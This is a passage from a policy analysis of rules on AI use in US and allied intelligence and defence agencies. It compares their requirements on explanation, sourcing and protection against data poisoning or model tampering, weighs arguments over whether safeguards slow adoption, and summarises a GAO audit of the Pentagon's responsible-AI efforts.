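The closest thing to a shared standard is *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and the FBI with cybersecurity agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It covers data supply chains, maliciously modified data and drift. The agencies recommend recording where data came from in a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite, checking hashes when data moves, and using digital signatures for approved revisions. These measures make alterations easier to notice. The guidance is binding only if an agency adopts it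 or a contract requires it. Because it focuses on data, it is little help against an intruder who changes weights in a running server's memory.

### Which demand binds whom

| Rule | Who has to comply | Explanation | Citation and tracing | Secret alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directives 203 and 206 | intelligence analysts | analysts must show their own reasoning | detailed sourcing | possible deception by sources |
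| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | mainly the Director of National Intelligence | standards for testing transparency | documentation of models and training data | policy on when to test for attacks |
| Directive 505 | intelligence agencies | staff can challenge outputs | traceability where practicable | provenance, audits and repeated tests |
| NSPM-11 | national security agencies | – | – | limits on suppliers, testing and security practices |
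| Section 1513 | the Pentagon, then its contractors | – | – | defences against poisoning, tampering and insiders |
| UK Data Protection Act | British intelligence services | reasoning on request, with exemptions | – | general data security |
| joint data guidance | nobody, unless adopted | – | records of data provenance | hashes, signatures and access controls |

The rules on citation are the most precise, largely because agencies had them before they started using chatbots. The rules on tampering are newer and mostly require preparation, such as writing a strategy or choosing a test. No American rule in the table requires a model's explanation to be faithful, so an agency could comply with all of them while using a model whose stated reasons had nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

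### Whether safeguards slow adoption

None of these rules requires AI to be free of risk. The statute calls for testing in proportion to risk, Directive 505 allows waivers, and even the rescinded 2024 framework permitted high-impact uses. American officials who favour speed argue that delay is itself dangerous. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe refuses to wait for a risk-free approach. He has a point, since agencies' informants have always carried risk too.

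Hegseth went further in a January speech, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Whether he is right surely depends on the decision and the safeguard. Comparing a model's hash with the approved one takes minutes, so urgency is a poor reason to skip it. There is a much better case for skipping a full audit of a commercial model's training data, which could take many months and still miss poisoned data, at least for tasks where analysts can correct mistakes.

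Critics say the government has removed safeguards. EPIC, a privacy group, says the June memorandum gives only "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The White House responds that NSM-25 burdened adoption with ideological mandates and encouraged dependence on single suppliers, though its fact sheet gives no examples of either.

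The new memorandum's text supports the critics on the uses of AI. The 2024 framework listed prohibited and high-impact uses, but the memorandum has no such list. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance covers only what other rules already forbid. The classified annex may contain further limits, but nobody outside government can rely on them. The criticism is weaker on tampering, because the memorandum requires agencies to test for integrity and to control what suppliers can change.

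A third group sees no need to choose between speed and safeguards. The Pentagon argued in its 2022 plan for responsible AI that trustworthy systems would overcome users' hesitation and so speed up adoption, and the GAO agrees. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI" (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026).

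The evidence that adoption depends on assurance is weaker than the claim's supporters suggest. Pentagon staff quickly took up the department's general-purpose AI platform, even though the division in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. People evidently adopt these tools without much assurance, but assurance can give them a reason to rely on the tools for serious decisions.

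The GAO's report is the best outside evidence of whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines. Of the 64 efforts in the 2022 plan, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI. Those tenets come from a memo, so the officials had not necessarily broken a rule, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

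Ten projects are a small sample of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February, and the survey relied on officials' accounts of their own work. It did not examine whether anyone had altered a model. The model registry and intelligence agencies' audits under Directive 505 are internal, so outsiders know even less about those agencies' systems. An agency could, without naming any system, disclose how many models it had audited, how many had failed and how many waivers it had granted. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, to define the council's duties and to address the staff shortage, but had carried out neither by 22 October.
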